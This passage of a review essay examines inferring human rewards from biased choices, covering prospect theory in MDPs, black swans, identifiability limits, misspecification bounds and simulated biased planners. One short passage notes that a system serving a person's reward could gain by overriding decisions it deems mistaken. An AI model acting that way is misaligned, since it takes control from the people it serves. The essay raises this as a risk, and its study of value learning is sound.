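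Trades between certain outcomes work better. If the cyclist would pay up to $1,000 to get a stolen bicycle back, that choice reveals how much they value the bicycle, because money is part of both outcomes. Theorem 1 covers this choice, so its useful advice is to ask people about trades that involve no chance, whether or not the trades are quick. This works for things that people can price, but it's much harder to get a sensible answer about a broken leg. The learner also still has to assume that each dollar counts equally.

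### Fifty small risks

Lee and colleagues' conclusion about longer horizons goes beyond their theorems. Theorem 3 shows that a disagreement exists for some problem with three states and two steps, but not that disagreements get worse as steps or states are added. Whether they do depends on what the person distorts.

Suppose the bicycle faces a 1% risk of theft every year for 50 years, and the cyclist won't replace it. The chance that it is stolen in that time is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If she distorts each year's risk, treating 1% as 3.97%, she estimates the total as 1 − 0.9603^50, or about 87%. If she instead knows the correct total and distorts only that, her estimate is w(0.395), or about 39%, which is almost exactly right.

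| Years | True chance of theft | Perceived, if she distorts each year | Perceived, if she distorts only the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 33% | 17% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 87% | 39% |
| 150 | 78% | 99.8% | 65% |

Suppose she has no value distortion and is offered a single policy that covers the whole period and pays $1,000 if the bicycle is stolen. With a one-year policy, she makes a mistake at any price between $10 and $40. With a 50-year policy, she makes a mistake at prices between $395 and $868 if she distorts each year's probability, but only between $389 and $395 if she distorts the total probability. In the second case, the longer horizon makes her judgment much better, but only because w hardly changes probabilities near 40%. If she distorts the total probability over 150 years, she is wrong again, in the opposite direction from the one-year case.

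Even if the cyclist distorts the probabilities every year, her error doesn't grow forever. Lee and colleagues prove that if the perceived transition probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, adding up the absolute errors over all next states, then the perceived probabilities of being in each state after t steps are off by at most t · ε by the same measure. For the cyclist, ε is about 0.06. After 50 years this limit is nearly 3, which is uninformative because such an error can never exceed 2. Her actual error rises and then shrinks. It is about 0.95 after 50 years and 0.44 after 150, when theft is likely under both the true and the distorted probabilities.

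A cyclist who distorts only totals may also contradict herself. She would refuse 50 years of cover for $600 because it seems to her to be worth only $389. But if an insurer offers her one year at a time and she considers each year separately, she would pay $30 each time, or $1,500 in total if the bicycle is never stolen. A learner that sees only the annual purchases will draw very different conclusions about her than one that sees her refuse the 50-year policy.

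Researchers who build MDPs with cumulative prospect theory must choose between these two versions. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work that applies the theory at every transition, which they call a nested formulation. In their own model, they apply it once, to the distribution of final outcomes over whole paths.

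Their opening example is a coupon that someone can use for one of two bets. The safe bet gives a 95% chance of €20. The risky bet costs an extra €5 and, net of that cost, gives a 51% chance of gaining €50, a 5% chance of breaking even, and a 44% chance of losing €5. The expected gain is €19 for the safe bet and €23.30 for the risky one, but cumulative prospect theory with standard parameters gives them values of 11.07 and 10.19, in line with most people's preference for the safe bet. This is a single decision, and as with the insurance, neither bet dominates.

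Brihaye and colleagues also prove that in their version the best strategy never needs to remember the past but may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that picks a definite action. Suppose a person can choose between a 50% chance of $70 and a 25% chance of $100. With the 1992 weighting for gains and no value distortion, these options are worth about 29.4 and 29.1 to her, but tossing a coin to decide between them is worth about 31.2. The toss gives her a 12.5% chance of $100, which she greatly overweights. Compared with the first option, it lowers her chance of winning at least $70 from 50% to 37.5%, but the drop feels much smaller to her.

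A reward learner that assumes noisy rationality would interpret the coin tosses as indifference or carelessness, when the person prefers tossing the coin to taking either option outright. Inference could also require a lot of computation. For MDPs, the algorithm that Brihaye and colleagues give for approximating the best value can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a reward learner would have to repeat this or a similar calculation for every reward it considers.

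### Black swans in an unchanging environment

The theorems about steps and states come before the paper's main subject, which is black swans, or rare events with extreme consequences. Lee and colleagues argue that black swans can also arise in a world whose rewards and probabilities stay fixed, if people misperceive those rewards and probabilities. The usual explanation is that the world changed in a way nobody could predict.

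They define a black swan of this type as a combination of a state and an action that meets two conditions. First, the true reward must be lower than the perceived reward by more than a threshold C, so the person underestimates the loss. Second, the combination must have a positive probability below some small ε, but the person's weighting function must give it no weight, so she thinks it can't happen.

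Their leading example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008. They write that the firm failed within 72 hours and that only investors' perception of it changed during that time, while the US government's estimate of its capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%. But this is a strange example of an unchanging environment, because a bank needs its lenders' confidence to survive, so the odds of failure change when investors change their minds.

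The death of Victor Prather is a better fit. In May 1961 he tested a NASA space suit on a balloon flight to 113,720 feet. After landing in the sea he opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water during the rescue, and drowned when the suit filled. An open faceplate had always been a danger, but the planners had treated it as a minor detail. This one accident illustrates the definition but doesn't show how often people make this kind of mistake.

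The definition is hard to apply with the functions psychologists have estimated. Tversky and Kahneman's w gives some weight to every possible loss, and it weights a one-in-a-million loss as if its probability were about 72 in a million. With that function, nobody regards a possible event as impossible, so no event counts as a black swan. Lee and colleagues need a w that is flat near zero, which is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's remark that people sometimes neglect very small probabilities altogether.

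The condition on rewards has a different difficulty. It subtracts a perceived value from an actual amount, so which events count as black swans depends on the currency unit. In dollars, the 1992 formula turns a loss of $1,000 into −982, so the person seems to underestimate the loss by $18. In cents, it turns the same loss of 100,000 into about −56,500, so she seems to underestimate it by about $435. With C set at $100, the loss meets the condition only in cents. Prospect theory itself doesn't have this problem, because it uses u only to compare options, and changing the unit doesn't affect those comparisons.

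The bias also runs in the wrong direction for the cyclist. The paper's w underweights rare losses, so the cyclist would perceive an expected loss of less than 10 and refuse to pay 15. That w better fits another of the paper's examples, a worker in a dangerous job who has never witnessed an accident, but a single w can't describe both the worker and the cyclist.

The remedy depends on whether the worker or the cyclist supplied the data. In the slides for their talk *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) suggest overestimating the likelihood of high-risk events that appear to have zero probability in the training data. This could help a system that learned from the worker. A system that learned from the cyclist already behaves as if theft were four times as likely as it is, so raising its estimates of rare risks in general would make it overpay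 by more.

### How much the misperception costs

For Theorem 4, Lee and colleagues use three MDPs: the real one, the one the person perceives, and the person's estimate of the perceived one from limited experience. The person now distorts the visitation probability, which is how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action over a whole run, instead of the probability of each transition, as in Theorems 1 to 3.

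The first half of the theorem says that as the run gets longer, the person's estimate converges to the perceived MDP. According to the second half, the perceived value of a policy still differs from its true value by at least a constant times

((R_max − R_bs) · ε_min − R_bs · ε) · (R_max − R_bs) · C / R_max²

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the size beyond which the person underestimates losses by more than C, and ε_min is the probability of the rarest black swan. So when people misperceive what they experience, more experience makes them more certain without making them right. Data had the same effect on the learner with a wrong model of the human.

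But the formula often guarantees nothing, because its first bracket can be negative. The theorem then only guarantees that the size of a difference is at least some negative number, which is true of any size. Since ε_min can't be larger than ε, the bracket is negative whenever R_bs is more than half of R_max. It can also be negative when R_bs is small. Suppose R_max is 1,000, R_bs is 100, C is 50 and ε is 1%. If ε_min is 0.5%, the formula gives about 0.16, which is tiny compared with a possible loss of 1,000. If ε_min is 0.1%, the bracket is −0.1 and the guarantee disappears. Lee and colleagues say that the bound holds under specific conditions on these quantities, but they don't list them in the theorem.

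The proof also has a weak point. It establishes a minimum for one part of the gap, then subtracts another part that is at most a fraction of the first. That fraction can be anything from zero to one, and if it is one, the proof only shows that the gap is at least zero.

Even where the bound is informative, it applies to the value a person assigns to a policy, and a person can misjudge that value without choosing a bad policy. In Theorem 1, for example, the person misperceives the value of every action and still picks the best one. In their slides, Lee and colleagues describe the result as a limit on approximating the true optimal policy, but they do not prove such a limit. The bound also does not include the horizon length, so it gives no reason to expect shorter horizons to help.

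### How soon the rare event arrives

Theorem 5 is meant to indicate how often people should correct their perceptions. Lee and colleagues claim that an agent will encounter a black swan with a probability of at least δ if it takes t steps, where

t ≥ log(δ / p_min) / log(1 − p_max) + 1

and the chance of a black swan at each step lies between p_min and p_max. (The conference paper prints the same expression for both. In the slides, p_min correctly uses the probability of the rarest black swan.)

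To test the formula, suppose the chance is exactly 1% per step. By the formula, the overall chance reaches 50% when t ≥ −388. Every number of steps satisfies that, including a single step, after which the true chance is 1%.

Two mistakes in the proof cause this. The proof starts from the probability that the first black swan happens at exactly step t, instead of the probability that one happens by step t. It then divides both sides of an inequality by the negative number log(1 − p_max) without reversing the inequality sign.

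The correct derivation is short. If each step independently carries a chance p, the chance of avoiding a black swan for t steps is (1 − p)^t. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore at least δ when

t ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − p)

If p is 1%, this takes 69 steps for a 50% chance and 299 for a 95% chance. If we know only that p lies in some range, the safe choice is the lower end. At 0.5%, a 50% chance takes 139 steps. Even with the correction, Lee and colleagues are right that more frequent black swans call for more frequent checks. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, which is a strong assumption in an MDP because each action changes later risks.

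*Position* (2025), a position paper on making AI safety antifragile (able to benefit from small shocks), goes further and claims that black swans are inevitable even in a simple MDP once it has several steps and rare transitions. In one sense this follows from the corrected formula, because an event with a 1% chance at every step will almost certainly happen if the steps go on long enough. But it will happen just as surely to someone who perceives the risk perfectly and has insured against it, so misperception needs separate evidence. *Position* cites the lasting disagreement among AI researchers about whether extreme risks are realistic, and infers that part of the field is misjudging the bad outcomes. Some of those researchers must be wrong, but the disagreement isn't evidence of whether they worry too little or too much.

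## Theory on separating a person's values from their errors

A cyclist who overpays for insurance may dread losing her bicycle or may misjudge the risk. Seeing how she responds to insurance offers at other levels of risk helps show which, because the observer has already narrowed the explanations to a few sensible ones. Without such assumptions, a learner must infer both what a person wants and how those wants lead to choices, with only the choices as evidence.

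Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's choices alone can't determine both their values and their errors. They represent the values as a reward and put all of the person's errors in a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A planner and a reward fit a person if the planner, given that reward, returns the policy the person follows. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

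### One purchase, four explanations

Suppose the cyclist faces a 1% risk of theft and can go uninsured, buy a policy for $15, or buy one for $60 with the same cover. She always buys the $15 policy.

| Explanation | Her reward for no policy, the $15 policy and the $60 policy | How she chooses | What a system acting on that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 0, 1, 0 | Takes the highest reward | Buy the $15 policy |
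| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Buys the $15 policy whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Anti-rational | 0, −1, 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Anything except the $15 policy |
| Biased | −10, −15, −60 | Takes the highest reward, but treats the 1% risk as 3.97% | Buy nothing |

Every row predicts her purchase perfectly. The first three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions. The fourth is the familiar account in which the bicycle is worth $1,000 to her and she overweights the risk.

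Observing her more, even in new environments, can't show which of the four explanations above is right. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what she would do in every possible state, and the first explanation still fits, because it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does. Other ambiguities in reward inference are milder. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Two reward functions can also have the same optimal policy in one environment and different ones in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational person in enough environments.

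A system that can't separate a person's values from their errors also can't find an option that is safe whatever those values are. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, whichever option it picks could be worth −1 to the person while another is worth 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar theorem for sequential problems. For any policy the system follows, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

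### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The usual way around such results is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

For any pair that fits the cyclist, one short instruction produces her policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another short instruction turns her policy into any of the first three explanations, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. So those three explanations are at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits.

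The true explanation, they argue, is longer because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are errors and how large those errors are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a separate figure for each. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument.

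This part is a conjecture, and the conclusion depends on it more than it might seem. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the indifferent explanation needs 50 more bits than the true one, it starts out about 10^15 times less likely, even though 50 bits is a tiny part of a program that describes a human. The prior therefore favours the wrong explanation only if the true one is longer. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it by calculation, because no program can compute these lengths in general.

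Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. In a reversed version of the biased explanation, the cyclist wants to lose money, with rewards of 10, 15 and 60. She still treats 1% as 3.97%, but she always takes the option that looks worst to her, so she again buys the $15 policy. A system acting on this reward would buy her the $60 one. Reversing the explanation adds only a couple of minus signs. A simplicity prior might favour the original by a few bits if the programming language has a built-in command to maximise, but a lot of optimisation software minimises by default.

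The choice of language matters in general. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but they would need to know the true pair to do so. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner only runs the policy.

### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a reasonable choice, that it cannot get from any amount of observed behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree on when somebody has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

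For the cyclist, it is enough to assume that she prefers more money to less, that the bicycle is worth the same to her at any risk of theft, and that she chooses the option that looks best to her and is mistaken only about the odds. The most she would pay to get a stolen bicycle back then gives its value to her, and the most she would pay for insurance at different risks of theft shows how she weights those risks. Assumptions about her reward alone would not be enough, because she could prefer more money to less and still buy the $15 policy out of habit.

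Watching her in many tasks is not enough to separate her values from her errors, because her behaviour in all of them could come from maximising one reward or minimising its opposite. Knowing the reward in some of the tasks helps. If a game pays $10 for winning and we assume she wants the money, we can learn about her planner from her mistakes in the game. A learner can then apply the same planner where her reward is unknown, as Shah and colleagues tried to do in simulation. This requires her to make the same mistakes in both kinds of task. A planner learned from written gambles could be wrong about how she crosses a road, because she knows that risk from experience.

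The observer can also use evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, though he has been betting as if he does. Alice may call because she wants the money and expects to win, since the cards make Bob's tens unlikely. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose, since he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she computes the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chance of winning is above or below one half. Brains don't have labelled variables, and even in code this works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really holds her chance of winning.

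### When an apparent bias is rational

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system which serves a person's reward can gain by taking decisions away from that person whenever their choices fall short of it. If the system misclassified reasonable choices as errors, it would override good decisions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that resource rationality could replace long lists of biases. The learner would give more prior probability to planners that use limited time and memory well. For example, habits save the effort of planning, and thinking of extreme events first can be a sensible way to choose which outcomes to consider. With this prior, a learner can recognise the goal behind a failed plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

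Assuming that people use their mental effort well solves part of the problem. It makes the anti-rational explanation unlikely, because the cyclist would be working as hard as a rational one to get the worst result. The explanation in which she wants nothing also becomes unlikely when her behaviour is mentally demanding, because she would have no reason to compare policies. But the assumption doesn't rule out the explanation in which she wants to do whatever she does, since that makes her perfectly rational with almost no mental effort. A designer would have to restrict the possible rewards as well. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They add that defending a bias because it suited our ancestors' environment assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's, which they regard as certainly false.

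A choice can also look biased because the observer has left out part of the problem. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies a perfectly rational agent that adds up discounted gains and losses. The process ends if the agent's position, which we can think of as savings, reaches zero. In one example, a safe action adds 1, while a risky one adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so it looks much better one step ahead. But when savings are 30 or less, a loss means ruin, which brings a penalty of 100 and ends all future gains, so the best policy is to take the safe action.

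When savings are shrinking, the best policy can favor risk instead. Suppose the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The best policy gambles in the 16 positions nearest zero, because the safe action would lead to certain ruin at the next step. So the agent avoids risk when its savings are growing and seeks it when they are shrinking, much as prospect theory describes, even though it doesn't distort values or probabilities.

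Chen also compares how much value the agent loses after a bad result with how much it gains after a good one. Far from zero, with wins and losses of equal size, this ratio is 1/z, where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves

γ · [p · z + (1 − p) / z] = 1

with p the chance of winning and γ the discount factor. The theorem assumes that the risky action has the higher average gain, that both actions gain on average, and that savings have no upper limit. For p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, the equation becomes 0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0, so z is about 0.467 and the ratio is 2.14. That is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for loss aversion, but the match depends on p. The ratio is 1.55 when p is 0.55 and 4.34 when p is 0.80.

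Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour, and the result would poorly explain the 1992 experiments, where students judged separate gambles that could not ruin them. The result is more useful as a warning to designers. A learner that evaluates each choice only one step ahead would mistake the careful saver for someone biased against losses. If it then corrected for this supposed bias, it would gamble with the savings of a person close to ruin. The learner needs a longer horizon, because the saver's sound choice looks like an error over a shorter one.

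### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

Hong and colleagues ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the designer's human model is nearly right. They set Armstrong and Mindermann's problem aside by assuming that a single reward fits the person's choices best under the true human model. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones.

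The worst case applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any human model, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as we like in every state, but who still causes a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. This person is unusually likely to choose the specific actions in the dataset. In one example, the action and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and the true parameter is near 0. The person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny window at 1. If the window is 10^−12 wide, the person still acts outside it more than 99.9% of the time. But if the one recorded action is 1, the learner infers a parameter near 1.

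Real biases don't centre on whichever actions a researcher happens to record. In better-behaved cases, Hong and colleagues' proportional bound applies. Its exact condition is strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of each choice's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · error in the human model

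where the model's error is an average over the states the person visits.

The last step of the published proof is loose because it drops a term that can have the wrong sign, but a shorter argument gives the same bound when there is plenty of data. Under the learner's model, the fitted reward explains the person's choices at least as well as the true reward does. This improvement in fit can't exceed the model's error, since no model predicts choices better than their actual probabilities do. Because of the downward bend, the improvement is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the model's error.

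For example, suppose a cyclist's $1,000 bicycle faces a 1% risk, so she should pay at most $10. She overweights the risk slightly and buys half the time at $11, with β at 0.2 per dollar. The learner knows β, assumes she weights the risk correctly, and sees her respond to many offers at $10.50. The model's error is about 0.005 and c is about 0.01, so the inferred limit can be wrong by at most √(2 × 0.005 / 0.01), or $1, which is also the actual error. For the original cyclist, who buys half the time at $25.50, offers at $17.75 give a model error of about 1.0 and a c of 0.0058. The bound is then $18.70, and the actual error is $15.50.

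The bound also depends on the offers. At $60 both cyclists almost always refuse, so c is nearly zero and the bound is useless. The condition can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also work out what the bound implies for false dynamics beliefs. If A is the number of actions, R the largest reward and Δ the largest total error in the believed transition probabilities for any action, then the human model's error is at most

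2 · A · R · Δ / (1 − γ)²

For a person who discounts too steeply, the limit is similar, with the gap between the true and assumed discount factors in place of Δ. Both limits loosen quickly as the future counts for more. With five actions and a largest reward of 3, the multiplier on Δ is 75,000 when γ is 0.98 and 120 when γ is 0.5. This gives some theoretical support for shorter horizons, but the limits only cap the error, which could be small at either horizon.

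In each of their experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the person, and nothing like the worst case occurred. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or discounted future rewards too steeply. In a game about landing a spacecraft, others misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly.

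Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and gave the learner a series of human models, from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing pad's position. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the reward had only one unknown number and each model in the series moved straight towards the right answer, which a designer's corrections may not do.

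### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they look for the exact conditions under which a standard human model is robust to behaviour that departs from it. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that a very slightly wrong model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

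In an invented example, a person values each day at home at 1 and each day away at 0. Each day she can stay where she is or move, and she always stays at home. Her discount factor is 0.99, but the learner assumes 0.98. Under that assumption, one reward that fits her behavior gives −19 for each day she stays at home, −999 for leaving and +980 for coming back. With a discount factor of 0.98, staying forever totals −19 / 0.02 = −950, which is better than −999, so a rational person stays. If a system uses this reward to plan for her with the correct factor of 0.99, staying totals −19 / 0.01 = −1,900, which is worse than −999. The system therefore takes her away from home and never brings her back.

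Suppose we add a reward for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. The two can be sized to cancel, so that no choice changes, but only at the discount factor the learner assumed. Because both can be as large as we like, a small error in the discount factor can do unlimited damage.

This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who assume that one reward fits best. Their assumption rules out the choice among equally well-fitting rewards that causes the problem here. In practice, a learner that prefers small, simple rewards would probably choose "1 a day at home" over the strange system of fees. The theory shows that observed behaviour alone won't prevent small modelling errors from causing a disaster, but it doesn't show that they usually cause one. Any protection comes from the learner's other assumptions about rewards.

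Even a learner with a correct model of how people make decisions can fail to infer the right objective. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

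Suppose two people can each have a doughnut now or a meal tomorrow, and both discount hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, which halves the value of the meal. The first person values the doughnut at 10 and the meal at 15, so she compares 10 with 7.5. The second values them at 4 and 3, so he compares 4 with 1.5. The difference is 2.5 both times, so if both people are noisily rational, they would choose the doughnut equally often. If a day's delay shouldn't matter on reflection, the meal is the better choice for the first person and the doughnut for the second. Offering the same choice a month ahead would distinguish them, since only the first person would then pick the meal, but people may never face such a choice in everyday life.

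### Learning from people who are not experts

Several recent papers try to get guarantees without assuming that people choose well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of human behavior with a limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes. The learner keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and under certain conditions the set narrows toward the right reward functions even if nobody in the data is close to optimal. Those conditions amount to people's mistakes being varied enough to rule out each wrong reward function.

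Suppose the designer knows only that the cyclist never loses more than $15.50 on a decision. In her old city she pays up to $25.50 against a 1% risk, so the bicycle must be worth between $1,000 and $4,100 to her. In the new city she pays up to $214 against a 20% risk, so its value must be between about $990 and $1,150. Together, her choices narrow the value to between $1,000 and about $1,150, even though she overpays in both cities.

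The guarantee depends on Kim and colleagues' main assumption, that the declared limits are true. If the designer had declared a limit of $5, the old city would give a range of $2,050 to $3,050, which excludes the correct value. Adding the new city would at least expose the mistake, because no value fits both sets of choices. Setting a limit is also difficult because the designer must already know something about what a person wants to know how much their mistakes cost. With true limits, the method can do better than standard ones. Kim and colleagues construct cases where their guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight, while noisily rational and ranking-based learners keep a fixed error.

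People who are still learning pose a different problem, since their early choices are worse than their later ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume a no-regret learner, someone whose total shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, grows more slowly than the number of choices. A system can then do nearly as well as the person by recommending whatever they did last time. For example, if each film earns between 0 and 1 point and someone falls short by 100 points over 10,000 films, the system falls short by at most 101. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much more the person likes one film than another.

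To recover the rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need a stronger assumption. The person must choose noisily rationally, with a fixed β, based on estimates that converge on the true rewards. The learner can then infer the rewards from how often the person makes each choice, provided it knows β and the sum of the rewards. Both results depend on errors that fade, so neither covers lasting biases like the cyclist's. If she keeps buying policies at $20 against an expected loss of $10, her total shortfall grows by $10 every year and her estimates never converge.

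The economists' models that Rawat and Rust survey assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, which may be wrong. It is then difficult to estimate the beliefs and the rewards together. For example, the most a boiler owner will pay for a service is the reduction in breakdown risk she expects from it, multiplied by how much she minds a breakdown. If she pays up to $125, she may think the service cuts the risk by 5 percentage points and mind a breakdown as much as losing $2,500. But she would make the same choices if she thought it cut the risk by 2.5 points and minded a breakdown twice as much.

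A known change in the reward can distinguish the two owners. If the government starts paying $1,000 towards every repair, the first owner's limit falls to $75 and the second's to $100. The observer must assume that an owner values a dollar of subsidy like any other dollar and that the subsidy doesn't change what she believes about servicing. The method still works if she is prone to probability weighting, because the fall in her limit shows how much weight she gives to the reduction in risk, whether that weight comes from a false belief or from distorting a correct one.

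## Simulations with known biases

A subsidy can help to separate what a boiler owner believes from what the owner wants, but nobody can check the answer against the owner's true reward. With a simulated owner, the experimenter sets the true reward and writes a program that plans for it with a chosen bias. The experimenter then gives the program's choices to a learner that has no access to the reward or the program, and measures how far the learned reward is from the true one.

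Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why real people can't easily replace simulated ones. Experimenters can't assign a bias to someone, and people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has discovered. Researchers could ask people to state their rewards, but they would have to make assumptions about the biases in those statements too, and might never find out if those assumptions were wrong.

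### Inferring temptation from a walk

Evans and colleagues did an early study of this kind with Alice and Beth, the two walkers who prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. They described a walker by how much she likes each restaurant, her beliefs about which are open, how noisily she chooses, how steeply she discounts, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Their program started with every combination of these traits equally likely, calculated how probable each combination made the observed route, and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

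Alice heads for the café but gives in at the doughnut shop. If she is naive and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step, these choices limit how much the café meal can be worth to her. The doughnut is five steps away and worth 7 on arrival. The café is seven steps away, and the meal is worth x one step after she gets there. She sets out for the café only if x/9 is more than 7/6, so x must be above 10.5. At the shop door, with the café two steps further on, she gives in only if x/4 is less than 7, so x must be below 28. The program similarly inferred that the café is worth more to her than the doughnut, but not much more. Its other explanation was that she chooses very noisily.

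In another test, a walker chose doughnuts on two out of three trips. The program still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared these answers with the judgements of people who saw the same routes, not with a known reward. They assumed that people understand each other well in familiar situations. The 120 people who already knew that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, another 71 people mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked these explanations higher. Temptation explains a route only if the café's value falls in a fairly narrow range, as in the example above.

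The evidence from the three trips is weaker than it looks. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that matches the program's 59%. They give a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but with 50 single answers, 7 points is the standard error and the 95% margin is about 14, so the result is compatible with people guessing. Agreement with people also can't show that an inference is right, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard.

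### Learning the bias itself

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases a walker might have. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from the data instead.

The simulations use random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carry a reward or a penalty. A simulated person moves one square at a time and sometimes slips sideways. There are six types of simulated people: optimal planners, naive discounters, sophisticated discounters, myopic planners, overconfident planners and underconfident planners. The overconfident planners overestimate the chance of a move's most likely result, so they walk too close to the penalties. Each type also has a noisy version, which makes twelve in all.

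The learner represents a person's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers repeat a calculation like the Bellman equation ten times. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each move. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it plans, so different weights can represent different biases. An algorithm can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the predicted moves match the person's, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards.

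Adjusting both the reward and the planner can't work without further assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can explain a person's behavior when paired with some planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way on all similar maps. They also make a second assumption, which differs between their two methods.

The first method assumes that the person's rewards are known on some maps. It fits the weights to 7,000 such maps, freezes the weights, and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's moves on 1,000 other maps.

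The second method has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It goes through these steps:

1. Invent 7,000 maps with rewards, calculate the optimal moves, and fit the weights to them.
2. Freeze the weights and make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 biased policies.
3. Starting from those weights and rewards, adjust both together to fit the biased policies better.

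Shah and colleagues scored each learned reward by having a system plan optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the system collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives these scores. The rows for biased people show averages across the five biases.

| Simulated people | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisily rational | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
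|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, no noise | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Biased, no noise | 86 | 75 | 87 | 87 | 95 |
| Unbiased, noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Biased, noisy | 55 | 84 | 93 | 85 | 56 |

When simulated people were biased but their choices had no noise, learning the bias was almost no better than assuming they were optimal. Both methods used a neural network that only approximates good planning, so an exact planner that ignored the bias did better than either. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

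Learning did help with noisy procrastinators. The first method scored about 99% for both the naive and the sophisticated discounters, while assuming noisy rationality with the same network gave 77% and 75%. But for noisy overconfident people, the first method scored 79%, below the 84% from assuming noisy rationality.

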